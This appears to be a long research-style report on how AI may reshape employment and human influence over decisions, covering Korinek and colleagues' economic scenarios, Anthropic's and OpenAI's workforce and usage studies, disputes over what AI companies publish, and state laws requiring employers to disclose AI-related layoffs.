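Each task is done many times, and AI may do it only some of those times. For example, AI may review some contracts while lawyers review the rest alone. A lawyer who gets help from AI still does the review, but with less labor. If AI does the whole review, everything the lawyer would have been paid for it goes to the owners of capital, even if the saving is small.

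Only knowledge workers, about 62 percent of the workforce, face this competition. Those who lose their jobs must mostly look for work in other occupations, which takes time. Wages in those occupations rise because cheaper knowledge work increases demand for their work. For example, if architects produce designs faster, there may be more buildings to construct.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
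|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of all tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when they do | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that is automation | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results for 2030** | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
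| Knowledge workers' wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among knowledge workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The gain in productivity is roughly the product of four numbers: labor's 60 percent share of income, the share of tasks AI can affect, how often people use it for those tasks, and the gain from each use. In the substantial scenario this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3 percent, where 0.45 is the 57 percent gain on a logarithmic scale. If people used AI half as often, the productivity gain would fall by half. GDP grows by more than productivity because higher returns attract more investment.

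Some of the starting values come from Anthropic's usage data. Korinek and colleagues use observed exposure to set the share of tasks AI can affect in mid-2026 at 14 percent, and the modest scenario's automation share is close to that of Claude's chat users. The values for 2030 are assumptions. When the researchers used US adults' answers in the model instead, the median GDP gain was 8.6 percent, close to the substantial scenario, but the middle half of the answers produced gains from 3 to 19 percent.

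### Changing one assumption

Unemployment in the model depends heavily on how quickly wages adjust. Korinek and colleagues assume that, within a year, knowledge workers' wages close half the gap to the level that would keep everyone employed. They acknowledge that economists do not agree on this speed. The table shows what happens in the extreme scenario when only this assumption changes.

| Time for wages to close half the gap | Knowledge workers' wages, compared with no AI | Their unemployment rate | Unemployment, all workers |
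|---|---|---|---|
| None (immediate) | −42.2% | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| One year | −11.5% | 17.9% | 11.9% |
| About seven years | +2.8% | 24.0% | 15.2% |

With the same AI and the same adoption, national unemployment could therefore be 15.2 percent or 3.1 percent. At 3.1 percent, unemployment would be below the normal rate of 3.8 percent, so Anthropic's proposed unemployment triggers would not be met, even though knowledge workers' wages would be 42 percent lower than without AI. Immediate adjustment is an extreme case, but it shows why a warning system should track wages as well as unemployment.

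The supply of capital matters just as much for wages. In the main version, investors increase the stock of capital by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the price of using it. If they increased it by only 1 percent, the average wage in the extreme scenario would be 9.2 percent lower than without AI instead of 9.7 percent higher, although GDP would still be 21.3 percent higher than without AI.

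Workers could lose heavily even without an extreme boom, so waiting for unprecedented growth before worrying about them could mean missing the harm. Korinek and colleagues combine the substantial scenario's capabilities, adoption and productivity gains with the extreme scenario's automation and slow job searches, and also assume no new human tasks and scarce capital. GDP is then 7.2 percent higher than without AI, but workers' total income is lower by 4.3 percent of GDP. Keeping knowledge workers' income at its old level would take 84 percent of the economy's gain.

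### When the scenarios would separate

All three scenarios start from the same mid-2026 readings, and nearly all of the difference in their results appears after 2027. *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) reports that Anthropic's economists think the next year or two could reveal which path the economy is on, though other shocks could hide the early signs.

The scenarios should diverge in the model's inputs sooner than in its results. The share of all work that AI performs is the share of tasks it can affect multiplied by how often people use it for them. In mid-2026 this was 0.14 × 0.10 = 1.4 percent. On the paper's growth curves, it would reach about 1.9 percent by mid-2027 in the modest scenario, 2.8 percent in the substantial one and 4.5 percent in the extreme one. A good measure of this share could give more than two years' warning before the extreme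 scenario's unemployment rate reaches 11.9 percent in 2030.

The current measure is probably too rough to distinguish the lower two paths. Observed exposure comes from one company's users and assigns zero to tasks for which they rarely use AI. The 10 percent figure for how often people use AI is a judgment. In a government survey, firms employing 32 percent of workers used AI in late 2025, but Korinek and colleagues chose a much lower number because these firms use it for only some of their work. If the true figure were 15 percent, AI would already have performed 2.1 percent of all work in mid-2026, more than the modest scenario reaches a year later.

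The model does not distinguish workers by age or experience, so it cannot reproduce the decline in hiring of young people, the clearest change in the employment data so far. It also leaves out advances in robotics, which could remove the jobs that displaced knowledge workers move into. The line between knowledge workers and other workers is uncertain too. In the interactive version, Anthropic suggests that displaced coders might switch to nursing, but the technical paper classifies healthcare practitioners, including registered nurses, as knowledge workers.

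The model does not include the further job losses that can follow when laid-off workers spend less. It also leaves out the effect of faster research on the speed of automation, except through the assumptions for each scenario. Several economists who reviewed the model thought it might underestimate how much AI could accelerate technological progress. These omissions probably make the extreme scenario too mild in some respects.

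### Human control over decisions

Richmond's human necessity rating comes closest to measuring human influence, because it identifies reasons employers cannot do without a person. Implicit alignment depends on such reasons. Court reporters, for example, are highly exposed to AI, but the law in most places still requires a person to certify the transcript.

The rating does not show how much that person decides. A court reporter who certifies AI transcripts without reading them is still necessary by law but no longer has real influence on the record. Each occupation also gets only one reason, and physical work takes priority over accountability. A surgeon would therefore probably count as necessary for physical work, and the rating would not record that the surgeon is also responsible for the decision to operate.

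The rating could still be a useful leading indicator if OpenAI repeated it every year. If legislatures began to drop requirements for human approval, one profession after another, the number of occupations that need an accountable person would fall, perhaps before employers cut any jobs. As with Anthropic's classifiers, analysts would have to rerate the old data whenever the rating model changed.

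Workers' answers suggest that they distinguish control from job security. OpenAI's *AI at Work, Spring 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,060 people and grouped them by Richmond's categories. Those in higher-risk jobs were no more worried about losing them than most other workers, but they wanted more control over how their employers use AI. Questions about job loss alone would not have revealed this difference.

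Korinek and colleagues' model has no measure of who makes decisions. Its automation share measures how much work AI does without a worker, but reviewing a routine invoice and choosing a company's strategy could count equally if they cost the same. An earlier draft research agenda by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024) listed decision-making power and income distribution as separate topics. Of the two, the 2026 model covers only income. In its extreme scenario, the income of capital owners is 81 percent higher than without AI, but the model does not distinguish between owners, so the result is the same whether the money goes to millions of people's pension funds or to a handful of companies.

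## What companies and workers that delegate heavily report

AI agents already do much of the work in a few workplaces, which we can compare with scenarios for 2030. In 2026 Anthropic published a study of its own staff, interviews with business customers and surveys of Claude's users. These sources cover things that usage logs and employment statistics leave out, such as how people check an agent's work and whether they feel they are falling behind. But the sources depend on what people notice and are willing to tell an AI company.

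### Anthropic's own workforce

For their October 2026 study of Anthropic, Wilmers and colleagues had access to records that few outside researchers could get. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) lists personnel files, agent activity logs, calendars, chat messages, hiring managers' interview scorecards, and conversations with 17 employees.

Across the company as a whole, agents worked six hours for every employee hour in August. In the research organization the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. The ratio compares time rather than output, because one person can run many agents at once and the study adds up their hours. Three agents that each work for an hour count as three hours, as 爱范儿's *看完Anthropic内部工作报告，真替应届生捏把汗* (2026) explains.

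Output has risen too, with engineers each submitting about five times as many code changes as in December 2025. Wilmers and colleagues also compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not, and found that adopters later added much more code. The company deleted or reversed agents' code no more often than people's. However, engineers chose when to adopt agents, and some may have done so just as they started a project that needed a lot of new code. A low rate of reversals is also weak evidence of quality if nobody has time to read the code closely.

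*An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the share of employees' Claude sessions spent managing agents, which the study calls meta-work, rose from 10 to 22 percent. Meta-work includes writing instructions for groups of agents and having one agent review another's work. Because the figure is a share of sessions, it doesn't mean employees spend 22 percent of their working time this way.

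An earlier survey shows how quickly this changed. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) asked 132 of its engineers and researchers about their work for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20 percent of it. They generally kept strategy and design for themselves, but many expected that boundary to move as models improved. One engineer compared Claude to Google Maps, used at first only for unfamiliar routes and later even for the daily commute. Reliance can grow in this way without anyone having to decide to give up control.

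### How long it would take to read everything

Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck for what agents can produce. To show how narrow it is, they calculated how long employees would need to read everything their agents write in a week. They started from the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces, and assumed 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute:

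hours = tokens × 0.75 / (250 × 60)

*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the results for four groups of departments. The last column shows how much an employee could read in 40 hours spent only on reading.

| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Readable in 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | All |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | All |
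| Finance and accounting | 43 | 93% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 9% |

A week has only 168 hours. The 424 hours correspond to about 8.5 million tokens, or 6.4 million words, for each engineer or researcher.

This doesn't prove that the work is out of control. Managers don't read everything their human staff write either, and automated tests can check much of what a coding agent produces, because it is intermediate work. But 250 words a minute is a reading speed for ordinary prose, and checking a contract or a program takes longer. At 50 words a minute, even the marketing department's 12 hours would become 60.

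Engineers can therefore oversee their agents only by sampling. Someone who read for ten hours a week would see about 2 percent of the output, so their influence would depend on which 2 percent they read. Agents are currently poor at choosing what needs a person's attention. One engineer complained that they ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger. Hochstein, who writes about software failures, attributes this to agents' poor grasp of what the people they work with are doing and need. Some employees now have another agent sort the requests. This saves attention, but if the sorting agent wrongly dismisses a request, the person may never learn that there was a decision to make.

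Agents also spend about 80 percent of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person. People still take part in the work, but the company has a reason to involve them less, since a session without any waiting would finish five times as fast if nothing else changed. Hochstein points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If it doesn't, the waiting may do little harm, and the company has less reason to stop requiring people's approval.

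Some evidence suggests that people still have a role in decisions. The median employee spends 20 percent more time in meetings than a year ago, and technical staff without management duties spend 16 percent more. Part of the increase comes from the company's growth, but employees also seem to spend more time on coordination and strategy while agents carry out the work. Calendar data can't show whether people's decisions in these meetings change what the agents do.

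### Fewer beginners, and a scheme for moving staff

Since early 2025, the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires has fallen from 27 to 9 percent, and the junior share of its technical staff from 21 to 14 percent. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) stresses that these are shares and that the company tripled in size. If technical staff also tripled, the number of junior employees roughly doubled (3 × 14/21 = 2), but it would have tripled had their share stayed the same.

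In an April 2026 survey, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI, according to 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese account of the study. Hiring managers now put more weight on judgment and the ability to work independently, and less on technical expertise, as one would expect at a company that delegates execution and keeps the important decisions for people.

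It may be hard to sustain, because people usually develop judgment by doing simpler work first. Hochstein warns that an industry that stops hiring junior engineers will eventually run out of senior ones. Anthropic can hire people who learned elsewhere, but that stops working if other employers make the same choice. The ability to oversee AI could then decline years after the change in hiring that caused it.

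Outside researchers have questioned the study's framing and the motives behind it because it appeared shortly before an expected stock-market listing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which draws on a Guardian article. An account of AI replacing junior engineers may appeal to investors in a company that sells AI. The hiring figures could still be accurate, but a company changing this quickly may have had other reasons to prefer experienced staff.

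Anthropic has begun building an early-warning system to identify which of its employees' jobs are at risk from AI, and a process for moving people into other roles. One team used to write short texts for the company's products, including the greetings on Claude.ai. In the spring of 2026 it started using AI to write them, and its members moved on to writing instructions and tests for Claude. Employees who had been at the company for at least a year were 50 percent more likely to change departments in a given month in 2026 than in 2025, though the program may not account for all of these moves.

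On a small scale, this combines a signal with somebody who has the authority to respond. It also depends on unusual conditions. A company that triples in size has plenty of openings, but most employers that need fewer staff would have nowhere to move people. The scheme can only help existing employees, so it misses a graduate whom Anthropic would have hired in 2024 but didn't hire in 2026. Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that companies' own measures cannot solve the wider problem of disappearing entry-level jobs.

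The scheme treats a successful transfer as the solution, which is reasonable for a program about jobs, but it would need other information to track influence. The team that wrote greetings lost its say over individual texts and may have gained influence over Claude's behavior in general. Another transfer could leave an employee with the same pay but much less to decide, and both would be recorded the same way.

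### What business customers describe

Anthropic's customers describe a similar change in hiring. For *Working with AI*, Anthropic conducted 66 interviews at 58 US companies. The companies included law firms, hedge funds, trucking companies and publishers, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*. Anthropic chose them for variety, so the proportions don't apply to the whole economy.

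Neely (2026) reports in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* that two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated a position. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed. About a third came from not replacing people who resigned. This fits the payroll data on young workers.

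Faisal adds that contractors, especially those abroad, felt the effects first. A warning system based on US unemployment would miss the effects abroad. For example, if an American company lets its contract with a support team in Manila expire because it needs fewer people, no US worker loses a job.

Neely describes a company that introduced an agent to check documents against its approval rules, then cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90 percent. Reviewers stop documents that should not go through, so the agent was taking over part of the company's oversight from people. People may still write the rules, but fewer of them will see the cases where following a rule leads to a bad result.

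The other company decided it no longer needed junior analysts because executives could now use AI to query its databases themselves. But the executives lost colleagues who might have questioned the figures, and, as Neely notes, junior analysts learn what to question by writing and defending such queries. Influence moved from the analysts to the executives, who came to depend more on the model's answers. Neither case requires a layoff, so employment records would at most show slightly fewer job openings.

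Anthropic's interviews could not include people whom these companies never hired. Employees may also hold back when they talk to their employer's supplier, even anonymously. *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks* (Cawley, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that leaders who push AI can make workers feel watched, which gives some employees a reason to be careful.

### Why heavy delegators are more optimistic

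Anthropic launched the Economic Index Survey in April 2026 to learn how Claude's users experience these changes. Anthropic linked about 9,700 people's answers to their use of Claude between mid-May and early June, using up to 20 sessions per person and excluding anyone with fewer than five. It then used the usual classifier to calculate each respondent's automation share.

Anthropic asked how respondents expected AI to affect six aspects of their work over the next year: pay, job security, the ability to find a new job, meaning, their own autonomy, and contact with other people. People with a higher automation share were more optimistic about all six, especially pay and finding a job. They also expected AI to be able to do more of their tasks.

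In the survey, the people who delegated most felt more secure and freer than the rest, the opposite of what one might expect if delegating work reduced people's influence. But this could be due to selection, because people who delegate heavily may have differed from the rest to begin with. Enthusiasts, for example, may both hand over more work and expect better results from it. Anthropic tried to account for this by adjusting for how long each person had used Claude, and the results hardly changed. Length of use is a crude measure of enthusiasm, though, since a recent user can be enthusiastic and an early one disappointed.

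Bargaining power could also explain the result. A consultant who charges by the project can delegate half the work to AI and keep the full fee, while a clerk who does the same may be given more work. In an earlier Anthropic study, among people who mentioned who benefited from their higher productivity, about 80 percent of senior professionals said that they themselves benefited, compared with 60 percent of early-career workers.

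Computing jobs were also heavily overrepresented in the sample, as in Claude's usage generally. Only 12 percent of respondents were women, who tended to delegate less than men in similar occupations. People who lost their jobs and stopped using Claude would be missing. The survey therefore describes people for whom AI has worked well enough that they keep using it.

The earlier study was less reassuring. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes how an AI interviewer talked with 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries in December 2025. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) reports that one-fifth voiced concern about economic displacement. For every 10 points of observed exposure in an occupation, the share who saw a threat to their own job was 1.3 points higher. People were more worried the more AI had sped up their work, though those it had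 slowed down were also relatively worried.

The two results can both be true. People can work faster with AI without delegating to it, and someone can expect a raise next year while doubting that their job will exist in ten years. The methods also differ, since Claude inferred people's occupations and worries from what they happened to mention in the interviews, while the later survey asked about expectations directly. Together, the results suggest that the people who currently gain most from AI are not necessarily confident about what it will lead to.

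### What self-reports can show about skills

People can oversee delegated work only if they can still recognize mistakes. In the Economic Index Survey, 68 percent of respondents said they learned more with AI, and 57 percent said it had made their skills more valuable. Heavy delegators were more likely than others to say their skills had gained value, and about as likely to say they were learning more. Anthropic acknowledges that such answers "do not rule out skill erosion".

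Suppose an accountant starts having Claude prepare tax returns. The accountant learns to give good instructions, takes on more clients and earns more, so both positive answers in the survey would be true. After two years, the accountant may no longer be able to spot a wrong deduction without help. The accountant wouldn't discover this in daily work as long as Claude was usually right, and would need the skill that had faded to assess the loss alone.

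Anthropic's 2025 survey of its engineers cites research by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, in which experienced developers overestimated how much AI had increased their productivity on familiar code. People probably find it even harder to notice the gradual decline of a skill they seldom use, because they can at least check their speed with a clock.

Testing people's skill directly would give better evidence than asking them about it. The proposed test of supervisors with planted bad decisions could be adapted by having people check the work without AI, then repeat the test a year later. If heavy delegators' results declined more than those of similar colleagues, this would be evidence that they had become less able to oversee the work, whatever they said about their learning.

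### Whether people would notice a loss of influence

Some people notice that using AI is changing their work. One Anthropic engineer said in 2025, "I like working with people and it's sad that I 'need' them less now". The engineer is describing a decline in the dependence on other people that underlies implicit alignment. A lawyer in the larger interview study wondered whether using AI to review contracts was eroding the ability to read unaided. Both remarks come from open-ended interviews, where people could raise concerns that nobody had listed beforehand.

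People also seem to see the danger to others' jobs more readily than to their own. In the Economic Index Survey, 10 percent thought they were likely or very likely to lose their own job within a year, while more than a third put the chance that a junior colleague would lose theirs above 60 percent. Wishful thinking may explain part of the difference, but the employment data also look worst for junior workers. Asking people about their colleagues might therefore give earlier warning than asking about themselves.

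Surveying people about their own jobs would not accurately measure gradual disempowerment, even if every answer were correct. Each person who delegates well may gain an advantage over those who don't, while institutions come to need all of them less. Thousands of respondents could then correctly report that their own position had improved.

Expectations also depend on experience with AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that over half of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 percent of US workers. On average, staff expect it to be able to do 75 percent of their work and US workers 28 percent, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary. In both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, so the gap doesn't come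 from different ideas about the labor market. Anthropic's employees may be too confident in their own product, but if they are right, most workers will not report a threat until it is close.

Workers who notice a loss may also have reason not to report it. One Anthropic employee described an "eternal pressure" to work fast and use Claude for everything. Someone under that pressure may hesitate to tell their employer that they no longer understand the work they approve. Questions about a particular decision would be easier to answer candidly than questions about influence in general. Researchers could ask who chose last month's supplier, what other options the employee saw, and whether the employee changed anything the agent had proposed, then compare the answers with the agent's log.

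## Who holds the data and decides what is published

A researcher needs an agent's log to compare it with an employee's account of a decision. An employer may keep records of its own agents, but only Anthropic can compare the use of Claude across thousands of employers, and only OpenAI can do so for ChatGPT. The two companies also choose the categories, decide which analyses to run and set the publication dates. The public therefore depends on them to publish warnings that could affect their own sales and regulation.

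### What outsiders can check

Anthropic publishes reports, a dashboard and files of aggregate figures, such as the share of each task's use that is automated. It has also released some of its analysis code and the wording of the questions it puts to its classifiers. OpenAI's equivalent, Signals, is available as downloadable tables on individual and business use. OpenAI explains the method in a data dictionary on the download page. The figures cover regions, age groups and types of task, and OpenAI intends them to complement official statistics and academic research.

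Outsiders can do useful work with such files. Brynjolfsson and colleagues combined Anthropic's automation figures with payroll records to reach a finding about young workers that required both sources.

Readers can also correct misleading comparisons. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* put the augmentation share at 52 percent, down from 57 percent in January 2025. Anthropic's later series gives 55 percent for January 2025, which would match the 57 percent figure if that figure excludes conversations classed as neither augmentation nor automation, since 55 / (55 + 41) = 57 percent. Calculated the same way, the newer figure is 52 / (52 + 45) = 54 percent, so augmentation fell by three or four points rather than five.

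However, nobody outside the companies can reclassify the conversations. Only Anthropic could discover that a new classifier raised the measured automation share, or that people make about 70 percent of the planning decisions in Claude Code sessions. If people's share of planning decisions fell to 50 percent next year, the public would learn of it only if Anthropic repeated the analysis and published the result.

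Privacy is a good reason to withhold users' conversations, which may concern an illness or a divorce. The companies could still publish the yearly share of planning decisions without revealing anything about any one user. Privacy also does not explain why outsiders have no say in which categories the companies use.

### The dispute at OpenAI

The most serious public complaint about how these companies choose what to publish came from Tom Cunningham, an OpenAI economist who left the company in September 2025. He had co-written research on how people use ChatGPT, according to METR's *Tom Cunningham*. WIRED reported on his departure that December, and eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) summarizes WIRED's account.

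Cunningham had grown frustrated with limits on publishing certain kinds of work and, in a farewell message to colleagues, described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other team member had left in the preceding months. Anonymous sources told WIRED that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing work on economic harms such as job displacement. They said it preferred favorable results, such as a report that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

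Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal message after Cunningham left, saying that the company should talk about hard subjects. But because OpenAI also puts AI into the world, he wrote, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". A spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, told WIRED that OpenAI had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, and that the team also studies where AI may cause disruption.

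Kwon's message could mean that a company that finds a problem should help to solve it. But a manager could also use the message to justify holding back a finding until OpenAI has a solution to announce with it. That delay would be harmful in a warning system, because governments and unions could have started their own responses in the meantime.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had made a similar complaint when he left in October 2024, saying it had become hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him. He led a team that studied readiness for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding the team and reassigning its staff. The team's economists moved under the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. This gave economic research a senior leader, but it may also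 have separated questions about jobs from broader questions about whether society was ready for advanced AI.

The evidence that OpenAI suppressed research is limited. eWeek's account doesn't identify a study that the company blocked, and much of it comes from anonymous sources. Researchers at any large company may also resent ordinary legal review. Still, Cunningham's complaint is more credible than a rival's would be, because Cunningham worked on the team and addressed the complaint to colleagues who could judge whether it was fair.

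### What OpenAI has published since

If the economists were mainly advocates, OpenAI's later publications should contain few unwelcome findings and present most results favorably. A policy document from October 2025, the month after Cunningham left, fits that description (OpenAI, 2025). It includes a note signed by Chatterji, the chief economist, which says that AI's biggest effect so far has been to help people improve their work and make smarter decisions. The note leads directly into the company's policy proposals to governments and its view that access to AI should be a right.

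The jobs framework of April 2026 is harder to dismiss as advocacy. Richmond analyzes about 150 million jobs and places roughly 27 million in the group at higher short-term risk of automation and another 36 million in the group that may reorganize with fewer workers. A company determined to hide the danger to jobs would be unlikely to publish such numbers. In the preface, Chatterji warns against both overstating immediate disruption and understating the long-run effects, but also lists the release of more advanced models among the ways OpenAI is helping people through the transition.

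The same figures can reassure or alarm, depending on how people present them. Morningstar reported the study as pushback against gloomier forecasts, with "just 18%" of jobs at relatively higher risk. It added that reorganization or expansion was more likely than outright losses among those jobs, but Richmond says this about highly exposed jobs in general. The 18 percent are the exposed jobs left after Richmond separates out those likely to reorganize or grow.

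Outsiders can check much of the framework because the 2023 exposure ratings are public and anyone can ask a language model to rate occupations again. Richmond's comparison with ChatGPT use relied on proprietary data, so outsiders cannot check it.

OpenAI's economists describe themselves in *The "How" and "Why"* as "a small team within an AI lab" and say they cannot be the only source of truth. Their list of subjects includes layoffs and the distribution of economic power. The second is close to the concern about gradual disempowerment, though their example in that part of the list is a paper on how agents affect work.

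This record rules out a general ban on discussing job losses, but the narrower complaint that OpenAI prefers hopeful results could still be true. The company's later openness may partly be a response to the WIRED report, and published studies cannot show what it left unpublished. Medical researchers deal with this problem by registering clinical trials before they begin, so that others notice when results never appear. An AI company could do the same by announcing each economic study, with its main measures, before looking at the data.

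### Anthropic's incentives

Anthropic has a different incentive, because its chief executive has long warned of large job losses. eWeek reports that David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused the company of "fear-mongering" to win regulation that would favor it. Axios points out that Anthropic also benefits from portraying its technology as revolutionary, since this attracts users and investors. An alarming result can therefore help both its policy aims and its marketing.

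By this standard, Anthropic's undramatic results are its most credible, because they don't help it sell Claude as a replacement for staff. Its economists have repeatedly found no relative rise in unemployment among exposed workers. Peter McCrory, its head of economics, told Axios that Claude tends to struggle most with the most complex tasks people give it, which makes human oversight more valuable.

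The study of Anthropic's own workforce is a less clear case. The fall in the junior share of technical hires is embarrassing for a company that warns about entry-level jobs, but it may also appeal to investors. An auditor could settle whether the hiring figures are correct from personnel records, without seeing any conversations with Claude, but the reasons hiring changed would still be open to dispute.

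The findings that matter most for human influence may be ones that both companies would be reluctant to publish. For example, evidence that customers approve agents' work without understanding it would make the product look risky and the customers careless. Anthropic has published some results of this kind, such as how little of their agents' output its engineers could read, but it did so voluntarily and could stop without breaking any rule that applies to economic data.

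### Outside economists with access to the data

OpenAI has brought in outside economists. Three professors work part-time on its team as economists in residence, and graduate students join as visiting researchers, according to OpenAI's list of collaborators. One of the students, Caroline Chin, co-wrote the study of people working outside their own occupation. In June 2026, OpenAI added the Economic Research Exchange, which aims to produce "credible, independent evidence" (OpenAI, 2026). By August it had selected 14 projects from universities and research institutes in several countries.

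Under the call for proposals by OpenAI (2026), these researchers design and carry out their own analysis with grant support, but they must sign a nondisclosure agreement and share intermediate findings with OpenAI's economists. They also coordinate publication with the company through a review that covers accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". The call does not give the company an explicit veto, but a dispute over context could delay an unwelcome paper, and an economist who hopes for continued access has a reason to compromise.

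The restrictions on data may matter even more. OpenAI will not share conversations under any circumstances, and its staff will not prepare custom data for individual projects. Applicants must name an approved measure of tool use that would answer their question.

Suppose an economist wants to know whether managers increasingly follow ChatGPT's advice on whom to dismiss. If OpenAI has no approved measure of this, the economist cannot read the conversations to create one and cannot count on OpenAI's staff to do it. The Exchange invites work on bargaining power, dependence on platforms and the use of AI in government, all of which bear on human influence. But researchers can study these subjects only as far as OpenAI's existing categories allow.

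### Embedded assessors

AI safety offers a stronger arrangement for outside review. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members at METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. Cunningham now works at METR on measuring AI capabilities.

In an earlier review, METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger of Claude automating AI research. METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the process and the differences between the two versions, so readers did not have to rely on Anthropic's description of what the reviewers thought. METR also said it would publish again if Anthropic's final text changed in ways that affected its opinion.

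No such arrangement covers either company's economic data. An embedded economist could rerun old samples with new classifiers, look at studies the company had dropped, and test categories its own staff had not considered. The economist could do this without reading private conversations, by using the company's tools and seeing only aggregate results. The economist could also check whether the privacy filters remove government agencies or other powerful institutions from the statistics.

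The arrangement would still depend on the company's consent. Safety assessors also have a clearer task than economic assessors would, since they can evaluate a particular model or a stated claim about its risks. An economic assessor would need agreed questions, and without them could spend a year checking figures that have little to do with human influence.

### Official surveys and employers' reports

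Statistical offices don't depend on AI companies for their data. A business survey can cover every industry, including firms that use several models or none, and repeat the same questions on a fixed schedule. But it provides little detail. For example, Korinek and colleagues could learn from a US survey how many people worked at firms that used AI, but had to estimate how often those people used it. A yes-or-no question also can't distinguish a firm that drafts emails with AI from one that lets it approve loans.

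Lawmakers have focused on making employers report job losses. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, policymakers lack reliable data on when AI contributes to layoffs, hiring freezes or the permanent loss of positions. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counts six federal bills on AI and work introduced in the year to mid-March 2026, most of them about better data or training. The table shows the main reporting laws and bills.

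| Measure | What employers would report | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York layoff notices | Whether layoffs are related to AI | In effect since 2025 |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Whether layoffs are connected to AI or other new technology | In effect since October 2026 |
| California SB 951 | Which job functions AI will take over, when it causes a mass layoff | Signed September 30, 2026; takes effect July 2027 |
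| New York AI Labor Information Act | Yearly effects of AI on the workforce, including hiring | Passed June 2026; awaiting the governor's signature in late August |
| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | AI-related layoffs, new hires and other job changes | Before Congress; not passed |

New York's experience suggests that asking employers is not enough. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that no layoff notice filed in the state in the year after the change cited AI. By contrast, in the first eleven months of 2026, the consulting firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas counted 142,393 job cuts across the United States that employers attributed to AI, or 21 percent of all the cuts it recorded.

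The two counts cover different places and employers, so they don't prove that anyone lied. But an employer has reasons to give different explanations to different audiences. Investors may like to hear that AI is making staff unnecessary, while a state labor department may ask questions. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that the New York checkbox would achieve little without clear guidance on what counts and whether answering is mandatory.

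Even an honest employer may not know whether AI caused a layoff, and GovAI questions whether anyone can reliably make that attribution. Suppose a flour mill loses its largest customer in the same month that an AI agent takes over most of its order entry, and the mill then dismisses 60 clerks. California's law will apply if AI caused the layoff "in whole or in substantial part", but the mill's managers may disagree about whether it did.

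### What California left out

CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) shows that earlier versions of the California bill would have provided a more useful signal by requiring employers to notify the state when AI led them to stop hiring for certain work, with a fine of up to $500 a day for failing to do so. Legislators removed this requirement before the bill passed. They also dropped a right for displaced workers at larger employers to bid first for other positions there.

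What remains mainly adds to California's existing layoff notices. The law doesn't change the size of layoff that triggers a notice, the 60-day notice period or the penalties, as the law firm Littler explains in *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. If the mill instead leaves 60 positions empty as clerks retire, it won't have to file anything. Yet reduced hiring is the main change that payroll studies and Anthropic's interviews have found so far.

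The state labor agency must publish quarterly summaries of the notices and, by January 1, 2028, report to the legislature on AI's effects on hiring. By then, the notices will cover only six months. Employers will have reported only layoffs, so the agency will need other evidence to say much about hiring.

New York's pending bill would cover more, applying to publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees based in the state, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Moves Toward Mandate on Disclosing AI Impact in Hiring* (2026). These businesses would file a report by March 1 each year, and the state would publish totals by industry, region and business size. The law firm Thompson Coburn notes that late filers could face fines of up to $500 a day but would have 90 days to correct the problem. Supporters were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign the bill in late August,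 according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). Giella's December overview of state laws does not mention the bill.

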